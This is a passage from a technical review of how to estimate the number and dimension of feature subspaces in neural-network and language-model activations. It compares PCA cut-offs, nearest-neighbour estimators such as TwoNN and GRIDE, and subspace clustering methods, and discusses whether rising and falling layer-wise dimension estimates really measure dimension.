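In a search for the subspace of months, every other feature in the activation is part of the noise. These features have their own directions, and some are much stronger than others, so a white-noise cut-off applied to a whole layer counts directions from many features together without identifying which ones belong to the months.

The cut-off can also fail when there is no signal. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in half of the 4,096 directions and 3 in the other half. With a million activations, a white-noise cut-off based on the average variance of 2 would be about 2.3, so PCA would report 2,048 signal dimensions. Parallel analysis avoids this error if the stronger directions are coordinate axes. If they are at an angle to the axes, every coordinate has a variance close to 2, and shuffling gives the same misleading cut-off. More data makes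 the problem worse because the cut-off moves closer to the average variance, so smaller differences in the noise count as signal. Penalised likelihood has the same weakness in large samples.

The median singular value may also be a poor estimate of the noise in activations. If features in superposition occupy most of the space, the median reflects features as well as noise, so the estimate of $s$ is too high and weak features are missed.

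Activations are not independent either. If 10,000 activations were really 1,000 distinct ones, each repeated ten times, pure noise would produce variances of up to $9.1s$. A cut-off calculated for 10,000 independent points would be $2.7s$, and most of the 1,000 noise directions would exceed it.

Dependence can also prevent PCA from ever recovering a weak signal. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) studies a simplified model of sequences whose tokens come from a finite vocabulary. It finds that, even with infinite data, PCA can recover the signal only if its strength relative to the noise exceeds $\delta+\sqrt\delta$, where $\delta$ is smaller for larger vocabularies. A plausible reason is that additional text repeats the same token vectors instead of adding fresh noise that would average out.

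No one appears to have tested directly whether the weaker directions of a language model's activations behave like white noise. Ettori (2026) assumes they do when applying the white-noise limit to networks in *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*. One method in the thesis compresses a network layer by layer, keeping only the directions above the limit, and then retrains the smaller network to match the original's outputs. It removed 81% of the parameters of BERT-base, an older language model, while average accuracy on three tasks rose by 1.8%.

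That is an impressive compression result, but it is weak evidence that the discarded directions were noise, because retraining can move useful information into the remaining directions. The number of directions kept also depends on which quantile of the measured variances Ettori uses to estimate the noise variance. Quantiles near the median gave the best trade-off between size and accuracy, and higher ones removed too much. A quantile chosen for this trade-off may not match the true noise level, because it reflects what the compressed network needs for its tasks.

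### Noise in nearest-neighbour estimates

Nearest-neighbour methods compare points that are close together, so even a small random displacement can affect their estimates. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) tested eight methods with and without noise. The table gives average estimates over 100 samples for five of them. The points come from a five-dimensional sphere of radius 1 in a ten-dimensional space, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every coordinate.

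| Method | No noise, 2,000 points | Noise, 500 points | Noise, 2,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 5.0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Local PCA | 5.0 | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| Curvature-adjusted PCA | 5.0 | 7.4 | 9.8 |
| DANCo | 6.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| Maximum likelihood | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |

Across the survey's 18 manifolds, the methods that were best on clean data, including the first four in the table, were generally affected most by noise. With 2,000 noisy points, two of them gave estimates close to 10, the number of axes. Maximum likelihood did better here, but it tends to underestimate on clean data, so part of its advantage may come from that error offsetting the upward bias from noise.

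Noise can offset an estimator's tendency to underestimate dimension, making the result look accurate. For a 20-dimensional sphere, TwoNN gave an estimate of 15.9 with 500 clean points and 20.8 with 500 noisy ones. With 2,000 noisy points, the estimate rose to 22.7. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux regard the apparent improvement as an artefact of the noise.

Ong and colleagues report a similar trend for 2,500 points from a six-dimensional sphere in an 11-dimensional space. TwoNN's estimate is 5.85 without noise, 8.58 at the lower noise level and 10.23 at the higher one. Their own estimator, L2N2, averages the logarithm of the logarithm of the distance ratio. It gives 6.10, 6.16 and 8.48 in the same three cases.

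These figures do not show that L2N2 tolerates noise better, because the TwoNN results come from an earlier benchmark that may have measured noise on a different scale. At the lower noise level, the stated standard deviation is 0.01, which would typically put two noisy copies of the same point about 0.05 apart. Neighbouring points on the sphere are about 0.35 apart, so noise this small should hardly affect TwoNN. Another method, WODCap, returned 6.93 at every noise level, but that stability is not reassuring, because its average error on clean benchmark data was 41%.

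*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026), a preprint on how building symmetry into a network reduces its need for data, reports a more extreme failure. Before applying dimension estimators to the networks' representations, Adly tested the estimators on spheres of known dimension in a 32-dimensional space, with 500 points and noise of 0.05. TwoNN estimated the dimension of a circle as 18.7 instead of 1. Adly considered the calibration a failure and drew no conclusions from the estimates for the networks.

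### Why more data alone does not help

Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $D$ coordinates typically separates two copies of the same point by $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. Its effect on a dimension estimate depends on how this separation compares with the distance between neighbours. Huang and colleagues therefore measured noise relative to the spacing between neighbours, and included the factor $\sqrt{2D}$, when they tested ten estimators on simulated manifolds.

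For a circle of radius 1, the noise in Adly's settings typically separates two points by $0.05\times\sqrt{64}=0.4$. Without noise, the median distance from one of 500 points to its nearest neighbour would be about 0.004. The two nearest neighbours of a noisy point therefore depend mainly on the noise, which extends in all 32 dimensions.

Adding points reduces the distance between neighbours but leaves the noise unchanged. On the five-dimensional sphere in the table, the median distance to the nearest neighbour would be about 0.38 with 500 clean points and 0.29 with 2,000, while the noise separation stays at 0.45. This explains why the estimates got worse with more data. With enough points, an estimator that uses a fixed number of neighbours would measure only the noise.

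Having more axes does not by itself make a dimension estimate worse. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) placed noise-free 50-dimensional balls in spaces with different numbers of axes. TwoNN and maximum likelihood underestimated the dimension by much the same amount in each space. Estimates get worse when there is a little noise along every axis. In the 4,096-dimensional space of Llama-3.1-8B, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate separates two copies of the same point by 0.9, almost the full radius of a calendar circle of radius 1.

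PCA would easily find the plane of the same circle. Points spread evenly around it have variance 0.5 in each of two directions, which is 5,000 times the noise variance of 0.0001. A ratio of 6.4 is enough even with 100 activations. Adly's circle, if its radius is 1, has 200 times the noise variance in each of its two directions, and the threshold ratio there is only 0.25. PCA could easily find the plane in data for which TwoNN returns 18.7.

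The difference arises because PCA combines all the points to estimate each direction, so much of the noise averages out. TwoNN also averages over points, but only after noise has distorted each distance ratio. PCA can therefore recover the linear dimension from data too noisy for nearest neighbours to reveal the intrinsic dimension. Projecting Adly's data onto the two strongest components first would lower TwoNN's estimate to about 2, not 1, because the remaining noise spreads the points across a band much wider than the distance between neighbours.

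### What larger neighbourhoods gain and lose

Using more distant neighbours, as GRIDE does, reduces the effect of noise. The spread of the points along the subspace grows with the neighbourhood, while the noise stays the same size. If the neighbourhood is much larger than the noise, the distances between points reflect the shape of the data rather than the noise.

Larger neighbourhoods also make the estimates more sensitive to curvature. On a noise-free five-dimensional sphere, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux found that larger neighbourhoods raised local PCA's estimates and lowered those of maximum likelihood, though both were fairly stable between 20 and 50 neighbours. They describe a "noise curvature dilemma", in which large neighbourhoods are needed to handle noise but small ones are needed to handle curvature. In their tests, changing the sphere's radius made no difference without noise, but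 with noise the estimates deteriorated faster on the smaller, more strongly curved sphere.

Sometimes no neighbourhood size satisfies both requirements. For the calendar circle in 4,096 dimensions, a neighbourhood would have to be much larger than 0.9 to overcome the noise, but it would then include most of the circle, which has radius 1. Local PCA has a similar problem on the noisy five-dimensional sphere. In a flat five-dimensional patch of radius $r$, the variance in each direction is $r^2/7$. The 5% rule therefore counts noise of variance 0.01 as extra dimensions unless $r$ exceeds about 1.15, and a patch that large on a sphere of radius 1 is far from flat.

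Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux note that some researchers therefore estimate an "effective dimension" instead, a dimension sufficient to describe the data at a chosen scale. It has no standard definition, and the user must again choose the scale. Dimension is easier to estimate for flat feature subspaces, provided that the activations fill them evenly, because curvature doesn't limit the neighbourhood's size. The neighbourhood can grow until it reaches the edge of the data or includes points from another subspace.

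## What happens when subspaces intersect or are active together

Under the union model, two subspaces may share some directions, so activations near the shared part fit both. Under the sum model, several subspaces contribute to the same activation, even if they share no directions. This simultaneous activity is the more serious problem for methods that compare whole activations.

### Principal angles and affinity

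The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already used, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of $U^\top V$. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues combine them into the normalised affinity,

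$$\mathrm{aff} = \sqrt{\frac{\cos^2\theta_1 + \dots + \cos^2\theta_d}{d}},$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the smaller subspace. The affinity is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other.

Suppose two 10-dimensional subspaces share five directions and are otherwise perpendicular. Five of the principal angles are 0 degrees and five are 90, so the affinity is $\sqrt{5/10} = 0.71$. The smallest angle would be 0 whether the subspaces shared one direction or nine, so it is much less informative about the overlap.

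Affinity also determines how similar points from different subspaces look. Two random points of length one in the same 10-dimensional subspace have a squared inner product of 0.1 on average. If the points come from different subspaces, the average is $\mathrm{aff}^2/10$, or 0.05 in this example.

### How much overlap the theorems allow

Elhamifar and Vidal's early guarantee for SSC did not cover intersecting subspaces, because it required the cosine of every principal angle to be below about $1/\sqrt d$. Later theorems limit the affinity instead. The table gives conditions under which the similarity graph has no false edges with high probability, assuming the points are spread evenly over each subspace. $N$ is the total number of points, $\rho$ the number of points per dimension, $D$ the number of axes and $\sigma$ the typical length of the noise relative to the signal.

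| Method | Noise | Affinity at most | Points per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSC | None | $\dfrac{c\sqrt{\log\rho}}{8\sqrt2\,\log N}$ | More than 1 |
| SSC with an error penalty | Moderate | $\kappa/\log N$ | More than a fixed constant |
| Thresholding | None | $\dfrac{1}{15\log N}$ | At least 6, with $d$ neighbours per point |
| Thresholding | Any level that keeps the limit positive | $\dfrac{1}{15\log N}-\sigma(1+\sigma)\sqrt{\dfrac{d}{D\log N}}$ | At least 6, with $d$ neighbours per point |

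Soltanolkotabi and Candès gave the conditions for SSC, and Soltanolkotabi and colleagues gave the conditions for SSC with noise. Heckel and Bölcskei gave the conditions for thresholding. *Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2013) also extends the noise-free analysis of SSC to noisy data and covers overlapping subspaces.

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues point out that their condition lets the number of shared directions grow almost in proportion to $d$, which is true for very large $d$ but not at realistic sizes. Two subspaces that share a single direction have an affinity of at least $1/\sqrt d$. With two subspaces and six points per dimension on each, the noise-free thresholding condition therefore holds only if $d$ exceeds about 38,000. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have only 4,096 dimensions, so the theorem cannot cover any intersecting subspaces in them.

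The limit also gets stricter as the sample grows. Heckel and Bölcskei explain that this happens because the theorem covers every point, and a larger sample is more likely to include one very close to an intersection.

For noise-free data, *Neighborhood Selection for Thresholding-Based Subspace Clustering* (Heckel, Agustsson and Bölcskei, 2014) gives a guarantee for both the number of subspaces and their dimensions. The algorithm adds a point's nearest neighbours one at a time until they reproduce the point exactly, which takes $d$ neighbours in a $d$-dimensional subspace. The number of zero eigenvalues then gives the number of subspaces. But the theorem requires $d$ to exceed a multiple of the logarithm of the number of points. With the multiple from Heckel and Bölcskei's proof, which they regard as too large, no subspace meets this requirement.

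### Tests with shared directions

Subspace clustering tolerates much more overlap in simulations than the theorems guarantee. Soltanolkotabi and Candès generated two 10-dimensional subspaces in a 200-dimensional space, with 200 points on each. SSC produced no false edges when the subspaces shared up to three directions. Sharing three directions gives an affinity of at least 0.55, while the theorem's limit for these data is about 0.009, if 20 points per dimension are dense enough to set $c = 1/\sqrt8$. With up to six shared directions, SSC put almost every point in the right cluster when given the number of subspaces. Heckel and Bölcskei repeated the test with thresholding and got slightly worse results.

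Soltanolkotabi and Candès also tested whether SSC could find the number of subspaces, using three 20-dimensional subspaces in a 40-dimensional space. At an affinity of 0.9 and only 3.25 points per dimension, SSC found the right number and labelled every point correctly. However, these subspaces shared no direction, although they were close together.

Intersections do more harm when there are many subspaces. Rahmani and Atia (2017) show in *Subspace Clustering via Optimal Direction Search* that thresholding picks wrong neighbours when four 10-dimensional subspaces share five directions. To see why, suppose that each subspace has 100 points and that the unshared parts are perpendicular to one another. For a point with half its squared length in the shared directions, about 12 points from its own subspace and four or five from the other three combined have an absolute inner product with it above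 0.5. With 19 other subspaces, the number of wrong points rises to about 28.

Rahmani and Atia therefore compare points by a different direction. For each point $x_i$, they solve

$$\min_a\ \|a^\top X\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad a^\top x_i = 1,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the data points. The solution has small inner products with most of the data, so it tends to avoid directions that many subspaces share. The method then connects $x_i$ to the points that have the largest absolute inner products with $a$.

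The main test used 20 subspaces of dimension 10 in a 40-dimensional space, with 100 points on each. It used increasing numbers of shared directions and noise at 0, 10, 20 and 33% of the size of the data. The new method had notably lower clustering errors than SSC, thresholding and three other methods at all four noise levels. In a related test with six-dimensional subspaces in 20 dimensions, nearly all the methods were accurate when the subspaces shared no directions. When they shared four, the error of every method except the new one rose notably with the number of subspaces.

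The new algorithm also had a lower error on photographs of 38 people's faces, at 8.8% against 27.5% for SSC and 47.1% for thresholding. But these experiments measured how well the methods sort points. The new algorithm does not estimate the number of subspaces, and none of the experiments used neural activations.

Li, Rahmani and Li (2021) help to explain the method's success by analysing a close relative of it in *Provable Data Clustering via Innovation Search*. Their theorem allows the subspaces to share up to $2/(2+\pi)$, or about 39%, of their dimensions if the unshared parts are perpendicular and there are enough points. They note that no algorithm can label a point that lies entirely in the shared part, because the point belongs equally to every subspace.

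The theorem requires each subspace to contain a direction outside the combined span of all the others, so there can be no more subspaces than axes. An earlier paper, *Innovation Pursuit* (Rahmani and Atia, 2015), tested a case that meets this requirement, with 15 subspaces of dimension 30 that shared between 1 and 29 directions. Its method sorted the points better than SSC. With 29 shared directions, the subspaces' dimensions added up to 450, but the pooled data had rank 44.

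*Provable Clustering of a Union of Linear Manifolds Using Optimal Directions* (Rahmani, 2022) drops the requirement. In its analysis, successful clustering depends mainly on how far apart the unshared parts of the subspaces are, and every point needs a large enough unshared component. The analysis also covers the older method that builds its graph from a singular value decomposition. Rahmani shows that this method is the same search with squared inner products. The older method's graph had a narrower eigengap than SSC's in Soltanolkotabi and Candès's tests, so a graph that sorts points from intersecting subspaces well may be poor for counting the subspaces.

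### A line that crosses a plane

Nearest-neighbour methods assume that a small neighbourhood contains points from only one subspace, which fails near an intersection. Suppose that a line crosses a plane at right angles, with 100 points per unit of length on the line and 1,000 per unit of area on the plane. The expected number of points within distance $r$ of the crossing is

$$N(r) = 200\,r + 1{,}000\,\pi r^2.$$

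Comparing neighbour counts at radii of 0.01 and 0.02 gives a dimension of 1.2, and comparing them at 0.1 and 0.2 gives 1.7. Most neighbours come from the line at small radii and from the plane at large ones, so the estimate at the crossing always lies between 1 and 2. Local PCA can return 3 because the line and plane together span three dimensions. With the 5% rule, it does so whenever the line contributes between about 4% and 94% of the neighbours.

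An estimate can also be higher than the dimension of either subspace. For a point on the line that is 0.1 from the plane, a ball of radius 0.1 contains about 20 points, all from the line. A ball of radius 0.2 also includes part of the plane and contains about 134 points. The estimated dimension is therefore 2.7, although the line has dimension 1 and the plane has dimension 2.

In higher dimensions, few points are very close to an intersection, but a point's nearest neighbours are also far away. In the example where the subspaces share five of their ten directions, if all points have length one, only about one point in 18,000 is within 0.1 of the shared part, and about 13% are within 0.5. With 1,000 points on a subspace, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is nearly 0.6, so many neighbourhoods reach the other subspace. Polynomial fitting avoids this problem on noise-free data.

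### Why sums join the graph into one piece

The earlier example of the sum model has 100 blocks of dimension 2, with three active at a time. In the idealised case used here, every set of three is equally likely, the blocks are perpendicular and active blocks contribute equally. The figures below are calculated for this case, not measured on a network.

The chance that two activations share at least one block is

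$$1 - \binom{97}{3}\Big/\binom{100}{3} = 8.8\%.$$

The chance that two activations share all three blocks is 1 in 161,700. On average, an activation in a sample of 10,000 shares one block with about 864 others, two blocks with about 18, and all three with 0.06.

Under the union model, the correct graph would connect only activations with the same three active blocks. Most activations have no such match in the sample, so a method that gives each one ten neighbours has to include partial matches. If it ranks them by absolute inner product, about seven of the ten share two blocks and the rest share one. These edges form chains in which an activation with blocks 1, 2 and 3 connects to one with blocks 2, 3 and 4, which connects to one with blocks 3, 4 and 5. If the graph links every pair that shares a block, even two activations that share no block have about 53 common neighbours, so the whole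 graph is connected.

The eigengap does not solve this problem. Suppose that the graph keeps all edges, weights them by the squared inner product and contains a very large number of activations. If the points in each block spread evenly around a circle, the normalised Laplacian has these eigenvalues:

| Eigenvalue | How many | What varies between activations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| 0.673 | 99 | Which blocks are active |
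| 0.833 | 200 | Position within a block |
| 0.993 | 19,800 | Joint position in two blocks |
| 1 | The rest | Anything else |

The largest jump comes after the first eigenvalue, so the heuristic's estimate is one subspace. There is another jump after the 100th eigenvalue, which matches the true number of blocks, but there is an equally large one after the 300th, and the spectrum gives no reason to choose 100 over 300. In a finite sample, random variation would make both jumps less distinct.

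The methods that tolerate intersections do not help in this example either, because they require each subspace to have a part that no other subspace shares. Every block here belongs to 4,851 of the 161,700 subspaces.

### Why local dimensions add up

In a small enough neighbourhood, all the activations have the same active blocks, and the position in each block can vary separately. The local dimension is then the sum of the active blocks' dimensions, which is 6 for three planes and 3 for three circles. A local estimate of 6 could therefore come from one six-dimensional feature or from three planes. If the number of active blocks varies between tokens, the estimate varies too, even when every feature has the same dimension.

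This sum appears only if the sample contains enough activations with the same active blocks. With 10,000 activations of length one, an activation's nearest neighbour usually has one active block swapped for another, so it is at least 0.82 away. The first and second neighbours are nearly the same distance away, so TwoNN gives a high estimate of the dimension. For three circles, a rough calculation gives about 11 instead of 3. The estimate would approach 3 only with many more than 161,700 activations.

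### When block methods can separate the contributions

Block methods compare an activation with learned blocks rather than with other activations, so they don't need two activations with the same active blocks. However, they must identify which blocks are active, and contributions from other blocks can interfere.

Suppose that $k$ blocks are active, each contributing a vector of length one, and that no direction in one block has a cosine above $\mu$ with any direction in another. An inactive block can then receive a projection of length up to $k\mu$, while an active block keeps at least $1-(k-1)\mu$. Selecting the $k$ largest projections is certain to work if

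$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

Dalili and Mahdavi's guarantee has the same limit. With three active blocks, it requires $\mu$ to be below 0.2. Since $\mu$ is the cosine of the smallest principal angle, two blocks that share even one direction have $\mu = 1$, so the guarantee doesn't apply, however low their affinity is.

Interference is usually much weaker than in the worst case. With 16,384 randomly oriented planes in a 4,096-dimensional space and 64 active at once, the typical projection onto an inactive plane has length 0.18, and the largest has length about 0.55. A method could therefore pick out the active blocks if they all had length one, but it would often confuse blocks of half that length with interference. The blocks therefore have to be close to perpendicular, though not exactly so, especially if some features are weak.

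### Features that usually occur together

If two planes are always active together, the activations fill a four-dimensional space, and any division of that space into two planes reconstructs the activations equally well. Under Engels and colleagues' definition, there would still be two features if the coordinates in one plane were independent of those in the other. A method that penalises the number of active blocks would use a single block of width 4. Activations in which only one plane is active can help identify the two planes. If each plane is active in 300 of 10,000 activations, and the other plane is also active in 90% of those 300, each plane is active alone in 30.

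Co-occurrence can also give a similarity graph a clear but misleading eigengap. Suppose the 100 blocks form ten groups of ten, and each activation takes its three blocks from one group. Activations from different groups are perpendicular, so the graph can split into ten components, each spanning 20 dimensions. Ten subspaces of dimension 20 is a correct answer under the union model, but the subspaces correspond to groups rather than features. The grouping also makes local estimates easier, because only 1,200 sets of active blocks are possible, and an activation in a sample of 10,000 shares its set with about eight others.

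Block methods may handle co-occurrence better, since block-sparse featurizers did equally well in Jerpelea and Ananthram's tests whether the planted features were independent or correlated. The evidence from real activations is less direct. Huang and Hahn found no clear gap between dependent and independent subspaces in GPT-2, which suggests that a language model's features do not form groups as separate as the ten in this example.

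## Whether neighbour-based estimates on language models measure dimension

Researchers can compare an estimate with the true dimension on a simulated sphere or cube, but not on a language model's activations, whose true dimension is unknown. They therefore have to judge nearest-neighbour estimates on activations indirectly, by whether the estimates follow a regular pattern and predict anything else about the model. The estimates do well by that standard, but Schulte and Rügamer argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the estimates do not track dimension at all.

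### The rise and fall across layers

The pattern at the centre of the dispute also appears in image classifiers. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues ran TwoNN on the layers of 14 such networks (*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, 2019). The estimates rose in the early layers, to between 100 and 120 in most of the networks, and then fell towards the output. In the last hidden layer they ranged from about 12 to 25, and networks with lower estimates there tended to make fewer errors on new images (the correlation between estimate and error was 0.94). In an untrained network, the estimates were flat across layers. Ansuini and colleagues treat estimates above about 20 as lower bounds, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

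In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng and colleagues found a similar profile in language models. They gave five models 20-token passages and kept the activation of the last token, the only one that can carry information about the whole passage. The activations have 4,096 coordinates, but GRIDE's estimates of their dimension were in the tens. In four of the models, the estimates began to rise around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly come down by layer 20 of 32.

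Cheng and colleagues call this stretch an "abstraction phase" because simple classifiers became worse there at recovering sentence length from the activations, while their accuracy on tests of syntax and meaning reached or approached its maximum. Shuffling the text's tokens removed most of the peak, and an untrained model had none. Models whose peak began earlier also predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65, though the 15 data points come from only five models.

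Other groups have found the same shape. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, gave 28 models multiple-choice questions and used three estimators. In most models, the peak was near the layer where a confident answer first appears in the activations. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, report that layers with higher estimates also better predict people's brain responses to language.

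The estimates therefore measure something systematic that networks acquire in training. These results do not show that this is dimension, because any quantity that changes as a model combines words into meanings could have the same profile.

### Local estimates during training

*Less is More* (2025) follows the estimates through training instead of across layers. For each token's activation, it finds the 128 nearest neighbours in a sample of 60,000 and applies TwoNN to that group, then averages the results over all tokens. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on a collection of dialogues lowered the estimates for other dialogues from the same collection by 1.19 standard deviations. For text from Wikipedia and Reddit, the change was 0.1 or less.

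The average also tracked how well training was going. In one experiment, small networks were trained on addition modulo 197 using a fraction of the possible sums. Some first memorised their training examples and only much later solved new sums, a delay known as grokking. In those runs, the estimate for the training examples dropped as accuracy on new sums began to rise. Networks trained on only 10% or 15% of the sums showed neither the drop nor the rise. In another experiment, the average for a network that classified emotions started at 9.9, fell to about 7.3 after one pass through the data and then climbed back to about 8 while the network overfitted.

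*Less is More* tests the stability of its estimates by adding Gaussian noise to RoBERTa's activations. With standard deviations of up to 0.004 per coordinate, the average estimate changed little. At 0.01 it shifted by more than 1, which is larger than the rise that accompanied overfitting. It is hard to say how severe this noise is, because the paper reports how far the points move but doesn't compare this with the distance between neighbours. An estimate can also be stable under noise without measuring dimension. *Less is More* states that the absolute values depend on the settings and treats only changes within one model as meaningful.

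The estimates vary more between tokens than chance would explain. With 128 independent ratios, each local estimate would have a standard error of about 9%. In one collection of dialogues, the middle half of the estimates ran from about 5.5 to 8, a range roughly three times as wide as this error would produce.

### The Lipschitz argument

Schulte and Rügamer start from what the estimators would converge to with unlimited noise-free data. This is the pointwise dimension,

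$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r\to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r},$$

where $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the probability that an activation lies within distance $r$ of $x$. On a smooth surface, that probability shrinks like $r^2$, so the limit is 2.

A function is Lipschitz if it never increases the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor $L$. A Lipschitz layer $f$ sends every point within $r$ of $x$ to a point within $Lr$ of $f(x)$. The larger ball around the output must therefore contain at least as much probability as the ball around the input. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\log(Lr)$, which is negative for small $r$ and so reverses the inequality, gives

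$$\frac{\log \nu(B(f(x),Lr))}{\log (Lr)} \;\le\; \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r + \log L},$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of the outputs. As $r$ shrinks towards zero, $\log L$ becomes negligible next to $\log r$, and the two sides turn into the dimensions after and before the layer. A Lipschitz layer can thus flatten a surface into a curve, but it cannot spread a curve over a surface.

Nearly all the parts of a neural network are Lipschitz, including linear maps, the usual activation functions and normalisation. Standard attention, which lets one token's activation draw on those of other tokens, is Lipschitz only for bounded inputs. The true dimension should therefore never rise from one layer to the next. Yet Schulte and Rügamer's own GRIDE estimates for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B rise in the early layers, as everyone else's do.

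This also rules out a constant bias, because an estimator that was always 30% too low would rise only if the true dimension did. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimated profiles are "not even in a relative sense" comparable to the true ones, so researchers cannot rely on the profiles' shape either.

Assuming several manifolds instead of one doesn't help either. Pointwise dimension is local, so the proof applies to each manifold separately. Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension for each class separately in an image classifier, and those estimates rose too.

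### Dimension at a finite scale

The proof depends on letting $r$ go to zero, which is impossible with a finite sample. Suppose that 1,000 points lie on a strip of length 1 and width 0.0001. Neighbours are much further apart along the strip than across it, so TwoNN returns a dimension of about 1. If a layer then stretches the width by a factor of 10,000, the strip becomes a square and TwoNN returns about 2. The pointwise dimension is 2 both before and after, and the layer is Lipschitz, so the theorem holds. But at $r = 0.001$, $\log r$ is −6.9 and $\log L$ is 9.2, so $\log L$, the term that the proof neglects, is larger in magnitude than $\log r$.

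Detecting the strip's second dimension before the stretch would require about 250,000 points, enough for neighbours to be a tenth of the width apart. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the same effect in reverse, where multiplying one coordinate by a large factor reduces the measured dimension to 1. According to the paper, estimates can rise with depth, especially near the input, because they rely on a finite set of points.

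The estimate can therefore increase because of a real change in the data at the scale of the sample, even if the pointwise dimension is constant. Cheng and colleagues already accept that intrinsic dimension depends on scale. The theorem refutes the claim that early layers raise the pointwise dimension, but not the weaker claim that neighbouring activations come to differ in more directions.

The theorem has a further limitation for language models, because it compares everything that enters a layer with everything that leaves it, whereas the estimates use only the last token's activation. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, and each token's activation can move along its own line. If attention adds the first token's activation to the last token's, the result covers a plane, so the dimension of the last token's activation rises from 1 to 2. The theorem still holds because the two activations together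 had dimension 2 from the start. The contradiction is therefore much stronger for Ansuini and colleagues' image classifiers, where the estimates use all the numbers in a layer.

Schulte and Rügamer also make an argument about language models in particular. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, and any finite set of points has dimension zero. The set of all finite prompts is countable and so also has dimension zero, which means that, strictly speaking, every layer of every language model has pointwise dimension zero.

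This proves that an estimate of 20 is not an estimate of the pointwise dimension. But pointwise dimension is then a poor target, because it would be 0 for trained and untrained models, and for ordinary and shuffled text. Pythia-6.9B has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows some $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens, and we cannot tell from a sample of 10,000 that this number is finite. A sheet of paper also has dimension 0 if we count its atoms as points, but calling it two-dimensional is still sensible at the scales at which people handle it.

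### What makes the estimates rise

If the estimates do not follow pointwise dimension, the similar profiles across different models need another explanation. Schulte and Rügamer found that activations move apart in the early layers, and that the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. This moves the ratios of those distances towards 1, which raises the estimated dimension. For example, distances of 10 and 11 have a ratio of 1.10. Adding 10 to both lowers the ratio to 1.05 and roughly doubles a TwoNN estimate.

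The activations also get longer from layer to layer, but that alone cannot be the cause, because doubling every activation doubles every distance and leaves the ratios unchanged. Schulte and Rügamer also set aside the number of coordinates, which stays at 4,096 throughout, and the average angle between activations, which hardly changes.

They found a much closer match in how evenly the variance is spread over directions. If $p_i$ is the share of the total in the $i$-th direction, the entropy

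$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

is zero when one direction has all of it and largest when all directions have equal shares. In the language models, the entropy rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much like the estimated dimension. Image models showed a similar match. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest interpreting the profiles as changes in the spread of variance across linear directions.

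Earlier experiments by Ansuini and colleagues indicate that the spread of variance does not fully explain the estimates. They generated Gaussian data with the same covariance as the last hidden layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, so the variance was spread over directions in the same way. TwoNN gave about 18 for the real activations and a value two orders of magnitude larger for the Gaussian data. The estimate must therefore also depend on structure that the covariance misses, such as curvature or clusters. They also found that the number of principal components needed for 90% of the variance had a similar profile across layers in trained and untrained versions of the network, while the TwoNN estimate rose and fell in the trained version but stayed flat in the untrained one. The spread of variance may well drive much of the rise and fall, and repeating the Gaussian test at each layer of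 a language model would show how much.

### Nouns, prepositions and vocabulary

The estimates also depend on how many different words the sample contains. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, compared nouns and prepositions in the language model Qwen3-8B. They used 10,000 activations for each, taken at the noun or preposition itself, and a neighbourhood scale of 128. Nouns had higher estimates in nearly every layer. This may not mean that nouns have richer meanings, because the sample had more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 different prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 occurrences per word, prepositions had higher estimates.

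The explanation is that activations for the same word in different contexts form a cluster. Suppose there are $N$ activations, spread evenly over $n$ words, so that each word occurs $N/n$ times. Osman and colleagues write $k$ for the further of the two neighbours that GRIDE compares, so the nearer one is number $k/2$. If $k$ is smaller than $N/n$, both neighbours can belong to the same word, and the estimate describes how that word's activation varies with context. The further neighbour has to be a different word once $n$ reaches

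$$n = \frac{N}{k},$$

which is 78 words for $N = 10{,}000$ and $k = 128$. From twice that number, about 156 words, the nearer neighbour is a different word too, and the estimate describes how words are arranged relative to one another.

| Different words | Occurrences of each | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | Same word | Same word |
| 100 | 100 | Same word | Different word |
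| 1,000 | 10 | Different word | Different word |

In the first comparison, at least 98% of a typical noun's 128 neighbours had to be different nouns, while a preposition's neighbours could mostly be other occurrences of the same preposition, so the two estimates measured different things.

Osman and colleagues tested the formula on 11 samples, containing from 1 to 10,000 different nouns, at six neighbourhood scales. In all eight models, the switch came where the formula predicts, without any fitted constants. This also held with the maximum-likelihood estimator and with other parts of speech. The clusters were very clear in the early and middle layers, where nearly all of an activation's closest neighbours came from the same word. In the last layers of the most varied samples, that share fell to between 20% and 40%, still far above chance.

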